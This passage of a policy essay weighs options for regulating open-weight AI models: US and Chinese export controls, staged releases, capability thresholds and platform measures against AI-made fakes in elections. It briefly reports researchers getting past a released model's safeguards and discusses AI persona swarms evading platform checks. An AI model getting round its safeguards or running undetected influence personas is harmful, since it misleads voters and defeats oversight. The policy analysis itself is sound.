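No American rule seems to stop developers from publishing weights. The government has a voluntary review of the most advanced new models, but it reportedly exempts open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The White House has no plans to publish the review's framework, so outsiders can't easily check how officials use it.

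The newest American export rule concerns hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued it in November to stop Chinese companies and others from getting round chip controls by renting computers in third countries. It requires licences to supply advanced chips to some data centres that serve customers based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licences for such chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but mostly exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

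Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the government has also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule covered the weights of some powerful closed models but exempted any model whose weights were public.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they act at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, since a country without enough of them will struggle to train the next large model. But chip controls don't affect models that people have already downloaded. They may also strengthen the companies that own the most hardware, because an exemption makes it easier for American firms than for local ones to equip data centres in five named countries.

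China's decisions may matter more, since most of the leading open models are Chinese. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), Reuters reported in early July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options reportedly went as far as barring public release. Days later, Xi Jinping publicly called for more open source and sharing, but also for security and control. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

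On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools that discover software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would also prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data. But the draft would not cover anything already public or access through apps and websites, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Consultation closed on 15 November, with final rules to follow, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

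In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads it as a sign that Beijing can stop the supply of open models, even if it isn't doing so now. This should trouble anyone who values open models as a check on power, because an authoritarian government can decide whether new ones keep coming. But it can't recall models already released, so those would remain a check for as long as they stayed useful.

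### Comparing the options

Governments have several choices between publishing everything and banning everything. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which developers publish more of a model the better it does in a rigorous risk assessment. Developers can also stage a release by giving selected users access first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons before. But Fasano and colleagues easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards a few weeks later.

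Governments can also act on how content spreads instead of restricting the models. Platforms can stop paying for invented news and remove networks of fake accounts, AI companies can label the images their tools make, and the law can require campaigns to say when an ad uses AI. The effects in the table are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Option | Effect on decentralised harm | Effect on concentration | Reversibility |
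|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Adds some fakes and makes AI personas harder to trace | Weakens companies' control over access, but not over chips or unreleased models | New rules can cover later models but not existing copies |
| Staged release | Little, because a few weeks won't prepare an agency or an electorate | Little, though early partners get a head start | Full until publication, none afterwards |
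| Limits above a capability threshold | Little now, more if future models can run swarms unaided | Widens the gap between the public and whoever holds the best models | Regulators can move the threshold, but can't recall what passed |
| Ban on new releases | Small reduction, because old copies and closed services remain | Strengthens closed companies and the officials who grant exceptions | Easy in law, harder if open developers have closed by then |
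| Distribution measures | Potentially the largest reduction for fakes and personas, none for letters to agencies | Gives platforms and certifiers somewhat more power | Mostly easy, except for large identity systems |

The earlier example of a campaign with 1,150 fakes, 150 of which depended on open models, helps to explain the last two rows. A perfect ban would have to erase every existing copy of the models, which is impossible, and would still leave 1,000 fakes, a reduction of 13 per cent. A platform that caught one fake in five, whatever tool made it, would leave 920. In this example, distribution measures remove more fakes than a perfect ban would if they catch more than 13 per cent of them.

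Platforms may fall short of that, because they earn money from some of this material and their owners may enforce the rules against only one side. Disclosure rules do little about people who break the law, such as foreign operators. Neither distribution measures nor limits on open weights would stop honest citizens from flooding an agency with messages, so the agency needs its own defences.

A capability threshold is the most attractive of the model-based options because it leaves small businesses, researchers and activists free to use most open models. But testers don't know what to measure for democratic harm, as they roughly do for hacking and biology. A limit based on a model's size would miss small models that people make more persuasive after release, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Testing whether a model could run a thousand personas for a month without help would be more useful,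 but the test would have to keep up with changes in the platforms' checks.

If protecting democracy were the only aim, distribution measures would be the first choice on present evidence, and a ban on new releases would be the last. A threshold for cyber and biological dangers may be worthwhile for other reasons, and it would do little harm to democracy if it covered only a few models and courts could review it.

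### What would change the ranking

The effect on democracy depends largely on who would enforce the limits. A regulator with published criteria, independent testers and judicial review could restrict a few dangerous models without gaining much power. An administration that keeps its review framework private and can shut off a closed model by sending a letter would be a worse enforcer. People who think their own government is the most likely threat to democracy have reason to be warier of any power to restrict weights, even if they believe the harms of openness are serious.

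The ranking also depends on how much protection open models give. If hardware became cheap enough for a newspaper or a union to run a model close to the best, open models would become a much stronger check on companies and governments. If the leading developers instead kept their best models for internal use, open models could fall far behind what the most powerful organisations have. Open models would then offer less protection, so restricting their publication would do less harm.

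Better open models could make openness more harmful. The case for a threshold for restricting open weights would become much stronger if researchers showed that an unsupervised swarm had changed opinions during a real election, and that its operator had needed a private model to avoid detection. If researchers found the same results with closed models, that would instead strengthen the case for monitoring by AI companies and platforms.

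People also disagree about which countries' democracies to consider. An American official who considers only American elections may see little loss in a ban on open weights, since Americans have plenty of closed services to use instead. The loss is much larger for an election monitor in a country where the ruling party reads everyone's messages, or for a small government that can't afford to train its own model.

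Someone who is unsure may prefer the option that is easiest to undo. That seems to favour waiting, because a developer can always release a model's weights later but can't recall them once they are published. But licensing offices also tend to last, and the companies they protect have good reason to defend them. A temporary limit on a named capability, which expires unless the legislature renews it, would make a mistake in either direction easier to correct.
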